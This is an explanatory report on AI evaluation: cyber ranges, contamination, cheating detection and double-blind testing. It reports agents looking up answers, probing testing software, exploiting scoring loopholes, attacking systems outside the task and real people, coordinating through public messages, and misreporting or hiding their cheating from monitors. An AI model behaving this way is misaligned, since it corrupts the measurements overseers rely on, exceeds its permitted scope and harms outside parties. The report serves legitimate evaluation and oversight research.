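According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), UK AISI also misconfigured a router when setting up the network, so the models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The error probably doesn't affect the comparison with Sol, which failed on the same range. But it makes the perfect scores weaker evidence that the models could get into a well-defended company from outside.

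The network's machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. The institute had turned off some of Windows' protections because they didn't work well inside its simulation, and the software lacked the newest security updates. The network was also small, with no real employees and none of the old, forgotten systems that most companies have. Some of these features make Zero Energy easier than a real target, but the lack of old systems probably makes it harder.

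Better agent software, larger budgets or a human helper might have made the models even more capable. The most obvious flaw, the router error, is cheap to fix. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 in model usage, so correcting the router and repeating all 12 runs would cost about $2,000. If the model then succeeded in six of the 12, readers would know that the error had mattered a great deal, and UK AISI would have a range that could still measure progress.

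#### A test with no middle

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this range, so its true success rate there is at least 78% at the 95% confidence level. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, which gives a lower limit of 76%. Both limits are higher than the 61% for the six long tasks, but they apply only to further runs on the same network, while the 61% applies to new tasks.

Zero Energy's pass rate went from zero to 100% between one tested model and the next, and a jump like that gives a government no warning. On The Last Ones, models completed 16 steps, then 22, then the whole range in some attempts, so their progress was visible before any of them finished.

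Testers can also measure time and cost. Both models had perfect scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and cost about 60% less than the older model's $429. Tracking these measures could keep a saturated range useful for a few more models. It wouldn't restore the upper bound, because a model's speed doesn't show which harder networks it would fail on, and prices can also change for commercial reasons.

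### Ways to make the tests harder

Other testers have the same problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who says the company's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He wants tests that resemble real systems and measure how much effort an attack takes. UK AISI can make its tests harder in several ways, which don't all stop working at the same time.

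| Change | What it adds | Main difficulty | Comparison with older scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | A higher top to the existing scale | Timing human experts | Good, if the tasks are otherwise similar |
| Hardened networks | Resistance from security measures | The network may be impossible to break into | Weak, unless older models run too |
| Active defenders | A penalty for being noticed | Keeping the defenders the same | Weak, unless the defenders are fixed |
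| Real software | Flaws that nobody designed for the test | Disclosure and safety | Weak, since the flaws keep changing |

The most natural way to extend the time-horizon series is to add longer tasks, but a long task isn't necessarily hard. Twenty easy jobs in a row may take a person a week but a model only an hour. Length matters most when an early mistake can ruin later work.

The builders of a hardened network don't know whether anything can break in until something does. If UK AISI had run only Sol on Zero Energy, Sol's score of zero could have meant either that the test was too hard for Sol or that no attacker could pass it. The Astra results rule out the second explanation. Builders can avoid this doubt by planting a route into the network, but the range then tests whether a model can find a weakness that somebody put there.

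Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and found limits that did not appear on Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 100% of isolated tasks in two categories, compared with 94% and 85% for Sol, but that its attacks on fully hardened targets failed. Irregular's targets may have been better protected than UK AISI's network, the router error may explain the difference, or the two testers may have allowed different budgets. Running the same model on a corrected Zero Energy would help distinguish between these explanations.

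Irregular's results also suggest that tests of evading detection still have room to measure improvement. In tasks that involved evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, so the newer model had improved greatly at breaking in but hardly at all at staying unnoticed. Active defenders are therefore the most promising addition to the British ranges. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy still had nobody responding to alarms. In 2025, Ghanem said that a model's ability to avoid a monitoring system was probably the first thing he would want to check.

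The delay is understandable, because a defender is hard to standardise. Human security staff get tired, learn from earlier attacks and cost a lot to employ for a 42-hour run. An AI defender is cheaper and doesn't tire, but if UK AISI upgrades it whenever a better model comes out, a flat score could mean attack and defence had both improved. The institute could measure whether attackers are improving by running each new one against a version of the defender that it keeps permanently, and also run it against the latest version to see whether attackers are ahead of current defences.

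Real software is the only option that supplies new tasks without anyone having to invent them. New flaws appear all the time, so a tester could rebuild its test every few months, as OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra. But once the flaws are public, they go into the next model's training data, so each set is useful for about one generation of models. Unknown flaws avoid that problem, but a tester that finds one has to tell the software's makers and then can't use it for long.

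Realistic tests can also hurt people outside them. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It could not resume most of the paused tests until around the start of October. Scores from before and after the internet restrictions may not be comparable on tests where access had helped the agents.

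#### Building ranges automatically

All these options would be more attractive if a range didn't take five months to build. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that takes existing exercises, each with a single flaw, and links them into networks that an attacker must cross in several stages. Other agents then carry out the whole attack to check that it works. The researchers produced 1,148 ranges this way, four for each of 287 distinct chains of attack, so the number of really different tasks is closer to 287.

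Even a random sample of 287 ranges would let a tester credit a model that solved them all with a success rate of at least 99%, compared with at least 61% for a sample of six tasks. The tester could also keep most of the ranges in reserve and test each new model on a fresh sample.

Ghanem had doubts about automatic generation. In a real network, a document on one machine may contain clues about another, and a program that combines ready-made parts tends to lose such connections. *RangeFactory* also starts from existing exercises. If their solutions are online, a model may have memorised every step and need only work out the order. Generated ranges may be most useful in large numbers for measuring steady progress, with a few handmade ranges to check whether that progress carries over to more realistic conditions.

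### What UK AISI publishes about its ranges

UK AISI is much more open about these networks than it is about its chemistry questions, or than CAISI is about PortBench. It has described The Last Ones and Cooling Tower in a paper, and it released a full technical report on Zero Energy, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on the same day as the results. The report covers how the network is divided, which protections it has, where the models started, what they had to obtain and what went wrong in the setup.

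Because the institute published the router error, the missing defenders and the disabled protections, security specialists can judge how closely the network resembles their own. Without those details, 12 successes in 12 runs would have sounded more alarming than the evidence justifies.

The same details could help a later model. Developers will probably include the report in their training data, and a model trained on it could start with a rough map of the network and a list of its weak points, which might save it hours of exploration. An agent with internet access could also look up the report during a test. Neither would give the model the full solution, but in a range with only one scenario, even a general hint applies to the entire test.

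OpenAI may have seen far more than the public has. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so the 12 runs used roughly 900 million in total, with a great deal of repetition. Unless UK AISI had a special arrangement, those tokens passed through OpenAI's servers and included 12 complete, successful attacks. If the institute is worried about what OpenAI's next model might know, an agreement about those logs matters much more than the wording of a public report.

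For other companies, the public report is the more likely source. UK AISI expects to test their models too. A model that finished training before December 2026 can't have learned from the report, so scores from the next few months should be comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's. After that, the institute would do better to change the network's layout and weak points before testing a rival model. It could run Astra on the altered version to check that the difficulty hadn't changed, but it would have to compare hours and costs, because the pass rate might well be 100% on both.

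## Agents that find the answers during the test

An agent that finds UK AISI's report on Zero Energy online during a test gets help from it without having trained on it. This can happen even if the tester wrote the task after the model came out, and most checks for training leaks would miss it.

Suppose the library program from the earlier example belongs to a public software project, whose maintainers have since fixed the fault with 29 February. An agent with internet access could download the newest version and copy the two changed lines. It would get full marks, but it might be unable to fix a fault that nobody had fixed yet.

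CAISI calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a test task using information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. A programmer at work can read a manual, so an agent may read one too. But the first programmer to fix a bug has no finished fix to copy, so copying one counts as contamination.

Looking up a fix is at least easier to detect than recalling a memorised one, because a download normally appears in the transcript as a command and its result, while recall can happen without any visible step.

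### Six lookups in CAISI's logs

People have posted walkthroughs online for many of the 40 public hacking tasks in Cybench. In late 2025, CAISI searched the transcripts of tests it had already run and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench task by finding a walkthrough or the hidden string online, and one in which o3, an older OpenAI model, had done so. It found no such cases for any other model, including four of Anthropic's and two of DeepSeek's.

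SWE-bench Verified allowed the same shortcut as the library example. CAISI had given agents internet access so they could install the software each task needed. On 498 tasks, with one attempt at each, o3 succeeded twice after reading a newer version of the code. The test files included the projects' histories, and Anthropic's Opus 4 looked at later changes in some of them, but CAISI found no case in which it saw the fix for the task it was working on.

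These lookups were too rare to change the scores much. Two tasks out of 498 amount to 0.4 percentage points. On Cybench, three lookups would have added at most 7.5 points to GPT-5's score if it attempted each task once, or 1.5 points if it attempted each task five times. In CAISI's September 2025 comparison, GPT-5 led DeepSeek's V3.1 on Cybench by 33.5 points.

The errors may not affect all models equally. CAISI describes GPT-5 and o3 as newer and more capable than the other agents. Six cases are too few to establish a trend, but searching well is part of being a capable agent. If stronger agents look up more answers, their lead over weaker ones will look too large, and progress over time will look too fast.

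Whether the Cybench lookups were cheating is also debatable. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its instructions had not told agents to avoid online walkthroughs. The instructions for another benchmark, CVE-Bench, were too strict. They banned agents from looking up any further details of the software flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the program's source code. With rules like these, a score partly measures how a model interprets the instructions. CAISI has since rewritten the instructions.

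### Three reviewers and an answer key

CAISI found these cases with the help of AI reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer receives the full transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark. The list includes examples of what should and shouldn't count, and a category for anything else.

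Three models review each transcript separately. For each kind of cheating it finds, a reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the messages that a person should check. CAISI averages the scores and reports a detection if the average is at least 5. A score of 10 from one reviewer is not enough if the other two give 1, because the average is then 4.

The intended solution matters most in hacking tasks, where designers hide the string in many different ways. Without the intended solution, the reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts. CAISI also used disagreements between reviewers to identify unclear rules in its list, and found that clearer task instructions reduced false alarms.

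People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This removes false alarms but doesn't find cheating that the reviewers missed, and CAISI warns that there may be some. Reading a random sample of the other transcripts would help, but the sample would have to be large. If one transcript in 250 contained a lookup, which is the rate for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, people would have to read about 750 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

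The tester also has to decide how to score a run in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30 of 40 tasks but looks up some of the answers.

| Treatment of looked-up answers | Score if 3 were looked up | Score if 10 were looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 75% | 75% |
| Discard those tasks | 73% | 67% |
| Count them as failures | 68% | 50% |

CAISI suggests discarding such runs if they are rare, and having a reviewer model mark them as failures if they are common. But an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it, so counting the run as a failure could make a dangerous model look safer than it is. A better option is to close the shortcut and run the task again, if the tester still has access to the model.

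### UK AISI's count of attempts

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models tried to cheat in its hacking tests, whether or not they succeeded. The institute defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut. It had not prompted any of the models to cheat, but all five did in some runs.

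The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* cites a chart from the institute in which GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of attempted cheating, at 14.1% of runs, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6% and GPT-5.5 at 11.4%. The rate was 9.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. UK AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks that how developers train their models has a large influence.

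GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs. Five attempts at each of the 95 tasks in the institute's private suite would make 475, so these runs probably came from that suite. If they did, the 67 runs could involve as few as 14 tasks or as many as 67. Cheating on only a few tasks would suggest that those tasks were faulty, perhaps impossible to complete.

Searching the internet for solutions was one of the common methods, but most private tasks should have no solution online, so many attempts had little chance of working. CAISI saw something similar on Cybench, where all 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a hidden string at least once and none succeeded. Failed attempts don't inflate a score, and they may lower it if the agent uses up much of its token budget on them.

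#### What the monitor can miss

UK AISI used a language model to monitor the runs, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. If the monitor missed a quarter of the attempts and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 14.1% / 0.75, or about 19%. The institute estimated the monitor's miss rate by testing it on cheating that people had already found. That set would leave out cheating that is hard for people to notice, so the monitor may miss more than estimated.

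Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. When UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that in 40% of Sol's, the reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Testers therefore have to look mainly at what the agent did.

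#### Did any cheating reach the published scores?

UK AISI says that its staff review transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports. But it counts cheating as successful only if nobody caught it, and it would not know about such cases, so its statement is only as reliable as that review.

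People can't read everything in the longest runs, so reviewers have to rely on software to choose the passages they read. Even if only 1% of the 73.1 million tokens in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy were new text, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 37 hours to finish it.

The institute could measure how well reviewers catch cheating by hiding transcripts with known cheating among the ordinary ones. If it hid 20 and reviewers caught them all, it could say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 86% of such cheating. That figure would apply only to the kinds of cheating the institute had thought to include.

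A few undetected cases would barely change an average over 475 runs, but they could matter a great deal for a first success. If one of Mythos Preview's three completions of Cooling Tower had depended on an unnoticed shortcut, the success rate would fall from 30% to 20%. If all three had, there would be no evidence that the model could complete the range at all. It therefore makes sense to review the few successes on the hardest tasks much more closely than the rest.

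This takes time a tester may not have before a model's release. UK AISI warns that in the worst case cheating can invalidate a set of results, and says it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Where a private task's answer can still be found

If a tester invents a task and keeps it private, there is no walkthrough online, so none of the four Cybench lookups could have happened on such a task unless it had leaked. Private tasks about known software flaws, such as those in CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, are less protected because other people may have described the flaws publicly.

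The tester also has to store the answer somewhere to mark the test. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file left within their reach. An agent needs no internet connection for that, and the same mistake could happen with a private task. A private answer may exist only on the tester's own systems, which gives an agent more reason to search them. UK AISI found that models commonly probed the testing software for answers or attacked systems outside the task, including the ones they were running on.

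It is hard to remove every clue from a test environment. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an agent in an isolated environment worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history. UK AISI had taken steps to prevent this. The agent was not looking for test answers, but testers could overlook a solution in the files in the same way.

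An agent can also pass the scoring program's checks without doing the task. On CVE-Bench, at least five models produced the required effect on the target without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit, and several models found the same loopholes. CVE-Bench's developers later published fixes for such loopholes. With a fully private suite, the tester has to find loopholes without the public's help.

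Private tasks can also leak through an agent's network connection. An agent that searches for help may put part of the task into its query, and one that uses an outside service may leave files there. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent in a hacking test left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts and other material it had left behind, so agents were sharing work on the challenge even though the test's designers had published no solution.

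This also undermines the confidence limits for repeated runs, which assume that each run is independent. If later agents can use an earlier agent's work, ten successes may be one solution and nine copies. If the messages stay online, a developer may collect them as training data, which would contaminate the test for later models.

| Where the answer is | Does keeping the task private help? | Does cutting internet access help? |
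|---|---|---|
| A walkthrough of the task online | Yes | Yes |
| A public account of the flaw the task uses | Little | Yes |
| A file in the test environment | No | No |
| A loophole in the scoring program | No | Usually not |
| Material that another agent left online | Only until an agent leaves it | Yes |

### How much internet an agent needs

Cutting off internet access makes a test less realistic. Programmers and hackers both use the internet in their work, so an agent that can't may do worse than it would outside the test. CAISI found that agents most often used their access to install software. In hacking tasks, they also read documentation and consulted a public database of factorised numbers, which is useful for breaking some codes.

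In response, CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline but lets agents in hacking tests install software and visit a short list of approved sites. The stricter rule for coding makes sense because installing software was one of the ways o3 had obtained newer code containing the fix. A standard tool installed during a hacking task is much less likely to contain the answer.

"Fully offline" applies only to the agent's tools, so the company that runs a closed model still receives the tasks.

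UK AISI used to be more permissive in its hacking tests to make them more realistic. In the summer of 2026, agents in tests by UK AISI and Irregular acted on real systems outside the tests. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular had intended its test to be offline. UK AISI admits that it accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

The security changes UK AISI completed by October 2026, with help from the NCSC, also protect the validity of its scores. Before the incident, the institute had decided to grant access by default in hacking tests. Under the new policy in its *Incident Report*, staff must justify access, and the institute is building finer network controls into its ranges. Live monitoring can flag or block an action outside the task's scope while the agent is still running, which could stop a lookup before it spoils the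 run or keep a private task from leaving the test. UK AISI describes this work as a first phase.

UK AISI is also adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and that agents can solve them by the intended route. In some runs of the test that produced the incident, faulty instructions led agents to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The institute thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to take shortcuts, although some agents broke the rules even when they had correct instructions.

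This check doesn't work for a network like Zero Energy, which has no intended route and no answer key to compare an agent's attack with. Reviewers can only check whether the agent stayed within the permitted network and followed the rules, so the instructions for such a test have to be especially clear.

Testers could reduce the trade-off between realism and security by putting a dated copy of common software and manuals inside the test environment. Agents could then look up ordinary information but couldn't send anything out. The copy would have to leave out any version of a program that fixes the fault in the task, and testers would need to update it as tools change. To find out how much realism this loses, a tester could run the same invented tasks with the copy and with a closely monitored internet connection. If the scores were about the same, the tester would have little reason to keep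 the connection.

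## Testing without showing the tasks to the developer

Testing a closed model discloses the private tasks to the company that runs it, even if the agent has no internet access. CAISI avoided this with DeepSeek V4 Pro by downloading the model, but developers of closed models don't offer downloads. Most testers rely on the developer's promise not to keep the tasks. NIST has started a programme in which developers instead submit their models to NIST. In August 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside testers run private prompts on one of its models, using hardware meant to stop either side from seeing the other's secrets.

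### What a no-logging promise covers

Under a no-logging agreement, which companies often call zero data retention, the developer processes the tester's requests but promises not to store them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its August test, that such agreements and strict contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential.

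The agreement limits what the company does with the text afterwards. Its servers still need the text in readable form to produce an answer, and the tester can't check that no copy remains on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, found it unclear whether developers applied zero data retention to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify this.

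A company can also break its promise by accident. An engineer might save a day's traffic to track down a fault, then forget to delete the saved data. A system that detects misuse might save every request that mentions a nerve agent, and a suite of chemistry questions would trigger it repeatedly. An agreement that doesn't cover that system fails to protect the most hazardous questions in the suite.

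A contract lets the tester punish only the breaches it discovers, and leaks are hard to detect. The risk of a leak also grows with repeated testing. Suppose each test of a closed model carries a 3% chance that a copy of the suite ends up in somebody's training data. After 20 tests, the chance that the suite is still private is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. Nobody knows the real rate, but a tester that wants to follow a trend over several years has to keep taking the risk.

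Since testing is voluntary, testers are in a poor position to ask for more. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose semi-private puzzles CAISI used on DeepSeek's model, has responded by keeping a further, fully private set off companies' servers, so it tested OpenAI's o3 only on the semi-private set. This protects the fully private puzzles, but nobody learns how the leading closed models would do on them.

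### What each side needs to know

Bucknall and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of sets. Let *P*₁ be the information that the developer wants to keep private and *R*₁ the information it requires from the tester. Let *P*₂ and *R*₂ be the same for the tester. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

*P*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ≠ ∅ and *P*₂ ∩ *R*₁ ≠ ∅

which means that each side requires something that the other wants to hide.

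The model's weights (its parameters) belong to the first overlap if the tester wants to study the model's inner workings. What belongs to the second is less obvious. A developer doesn't need to read a chemistry question for its model to answer it, and sees the question only because the model runs on its computers. A technical solution may therefore be possible. If the developer did need to know the question, no hardware could hide it.

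Some developers do have a reason to watch the testing, though. Testers often ask for a version of the model without safeguards, and the developer may want assurance that the testers will stay within agreed limits and keep their own systems secure. A developer could reasonably want more assurance after UK AISI's agents acted against real people in the summer of 2026.

Developers who can watch a test can also help improve it. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who felt, after an early audit by METR, that they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give testers more information about the model without seeing the tests. That would make up for the missing advice, but somebody would still have to monitor a dangerous test while it ran.

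### FrontierMath and the question of "private from whom"

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In December, OpenAI announced a record score on it for o3, and Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems.

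Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. They had signed agreements to keep their problems confidential, and most thought that only Epoch AI would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. FrontierMath was therefore hidden from the public and OpenAI's rivals, but not from OpenAI, whose record score had made the news.

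OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally, as Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged in the discussion of the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement.

A developer can benefit from a test without training on it. In another LessWrong discussion, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one participant called FrontierMath a golden opportunity for OpenAI to check which of its methods worked. Another replied that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write a similar set. The reply is probably right about the research value, but it doesn't address how repeated checking affects the score.

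Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and colleagues that one leading developer tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the best result. Suppose a developer did this on 300 mathematics problems with 27 versions that could each solve 25% of such problems. The standard error of each score is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 300) = 0.025

or 2.5 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 27 will on average come out two standard errors too high, at 30%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

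A held-out set can expose this kind of selection, but 50 problems are too few to do it well. If the winning version scored 30% on 250 familiar problems and 25% on the 50 new ones, the standard error of the difference would be nearly seven points, so the five-point drop could easily be due to chance.

The holdout was also unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, complained that OpenAI would own and see even these problems. That matters more if the solutions are easy to work out. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. At eight hours each, 50 problems would take ten working weeks, which a large company could easily pay for.

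None of this shows that OpenAI's access raised o3's score. OpenAI reported two quite different scores for o3, and two for its smaller model, o3-mini. Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini produced a score of 11%, far below the higher of OpenAI's two scores for that model. A comment from Epoch AI under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests that extra computation, tools or voting among several answers could explain these differences.

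Anyone who calls a benchmark private should say who owns it, who has seen the questions and who has seen the answers. This also applies to government suites such as PortBench, which CAISI kept from DeepSeek but not from the cloud services that ran the American models.

### NIST as the party that holds both secrets

A neutral organisation can hold both the tasks and the model, and show neither side what the other has submitted. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary of this kind, though they expect developers to resist giving up control. In July 2026, NIST launched a similar programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs.

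Organisations can take part in NIST's testing in two ways, according to its road map (NIST, 2026). A data provider supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and in return learns how leading models perform on that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. NIST calls its test environment sequestered, meaning that the evaluating body holds the test data and never shows them to the systems' developers.

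The programme began with three tests, all of which require a model to interpret images. NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for just one model in mid-August 2026.

| Subject | Task | Test cases | Result for NIST's example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Estimate how likely it is that an image shows a device with one dot, two dots or none | 641 | Mean squared error of 0.27 |
| Human genome | Decide whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate of 0.56 |
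| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost of 0.07 |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. For each image, the model gives a probability to each of the three possibilities. If these are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and the correct values are *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, the error on that image is

[(*p*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *y*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *y*₃)²] / 3

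A program that ignored the image and always gave each of the three answers a probability of one third would have an error of at most 2/9, or 0.22. NIST's example model did worse, with an error of 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.30). It may still have recognised many of the dots, because a model that is always fully confident in one answer and is wrong 40% of the time would also score about 0.27. On the genome test, tossing a coin would give an average error rate of 0.50. At least two of the three tests are therefore far from saturation.

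NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the example model as open source, so NIST could have run it without asking anyone. The example therefore doesn't show whether NIST can solve the problem of closed models.

In its *FAQs*, NIST invites any model that works with the programme's interface and promises to protect models and data as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but not secret government material. It does not say there whether developers must hand over their weights. If a developer could answer NIST's requests from its own servers, the images would have to leave NIST, and the test would be no more private than an ordinary one. The word "sequestered" suggests that NIST intends to run the models where the data is held.

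The programme is also poorly suited to urgent or very hazardous tests. NIST takes models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, whereas UK AISI may have only a few days with a model before its release. A detailed question about making a weapon might also need stronger protection than NIST offers for unclassified data.

#### Blind testing of face recognition

NIST has long done this kind of testing. Its 2006 evaluation of face recognition used images that the developers had not seen. NIST (2020) describes the method. Developers, most of them commercial, sent NIST their algorithms as compiled libraries that fit an interface NIST had specified. NIST could run the libraries but could learn little from them about how the algorithms worked. It tested them on mugshots, profile views and webcam photographs, and published the accuracy of each one with its developer's name.

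Many developers were willing to take part. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, a 2019 study of differences between demographic groups covered nearly 200 algorithms. NIST has since renamed the programme and split it in two, but it has kept the submission procedure.

Large language models are harder to test in this way. A company that sends NIST its model's weights is handing over the whole product, and anyone who stole a copy could run it. Bucknall and colleagues, using figures from 2024, estimate that training the most advanced models costs tens of millions of dollars. NIST would also need enough hardware to run the model. Developers risk less if the tester never gets a usable copy.

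### How a double-blind test works

Google DeepMind announced such an arrangement on 27 August 2026 with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, and OpenMined, a nonprofit whose PySyft software coordinated the test. They call it double-blind because the developer doesn't see the tester's prompts and the tester doesn't see the model's weights. The test relies on a secure enclave, which encrypts data in use and lets outsiders verify which software it is running.

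Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in their technical report. Suppose a tester wants to put 500 private questions to a closed model.

One side starts the enclave, usually by renting it from a cloud company. That side can switch the machine off but has no other advantage. As the enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key never leaves the hardware, and the processor destroys it when the enclave shuts down. A technician who copied the memory while the enclave was running would get only encrypted data.

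Both sides then check the software, a process called attestation, because a program running inside the enclave can read the questions even if the cloud company can't. Before each layer of software starts, the machine calculates its hash, a short string that changes if anybody alters the software. The processor signs the hashes with a key it derives from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. Each side requests the signed hashes and sends a new random number, which the signed reply must include so that nobody can reuse an old reply. Each side then compares the hashes with those of the software it expected.

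A fingerprint shows what the software does only if somebody reads the source code, builds the program from it and gets exactly the same fingerprint. One honest person who does this and gets a different fingerprint is enough to expose a substitution.

If the check succeeds, the developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model into the enclave over an encrypted connection. The tester sends the questions and any scoring code. Either side can provide a mock version beforehand, such as invented questions in the right format, so that the other can write compatible code.

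Nothing runs until both sides have approved all the code. Because the code may also contain trade secrets, Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out some lines, provided that a program confirms the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list. Those operations might add or multiply tables of numbers, but they can't open a network connection or save a file where somebody could collect it. The tester can accept such code without reading all of it, because the hidden part can't send the questions out.

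The enclave then runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down. The choice of recipients matters because a developer that received its model's answers could often work out the questions. In the August test, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI decrypted the responses, and its staff judged them.

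### What the pilot tested and what it left to trust

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model whose capability the label "frontier-class" overstates. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. They were meant to draw out harmful answers on topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute then used its own private set, about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

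Trask and colleagues report no scores from either test, but they show that a large company's lawyers and security staff will agree to such a test with real secrets on both sides. The people who describe it all took part in it, and no outsider has published an audit.

Google had too many roles in the pilot. It owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. A tester who distrusted Google therefore still had to rely partly on Google for proof that the right software was running. Google couldn't simply read the memory, because Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware did the encryption. Trask and colleagues argue that defeating an enclave's protections would require the cloud company and the chip manufacturer to work together, but that is less reassuring when the cloud company also owns the model being tested.

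AVERI also couldn't inspect all of the code. Google's model depends on proprietary functions, and the team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted that the approved list therefore didn't cover everything that ran in the same enclave as the prompts. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, because each build uses private signing keys, but they could read its source code and compare its fingerprint with a published one.

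Nothing suggests that Google read the prompts. Somebody would probably have had to tamper with the system on purpose to do so, whereas an ordinary server can keep a prompt because an engineer forgot to delete a file. The pilot therefore protects against accidents better than a no-logging promise does. It protects less well against a developer determined to cheat. That protection would improve if the next test ran on another company's cloud and somebody other than the developer verified the software.

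An enclave also doesn't prove that the tester got the same model as the public. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it supplies the model and knows when the test is happening. The tester could ask for a fingerprint of the weights in the enclave and compare it with that of the released model, but Trask and colleagues don't describe such a comparison.

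### From five rows of data to an agent

Less than two years before the Google test, OpenMined tried the idea with staff of UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used nothing secret. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset for UK AISI's private questions.

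| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | UK AISI staff | AVERI and Singapore's institute |
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Test material | Five rows of public data | Unreleased prompts |
| Cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Who verified the software | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
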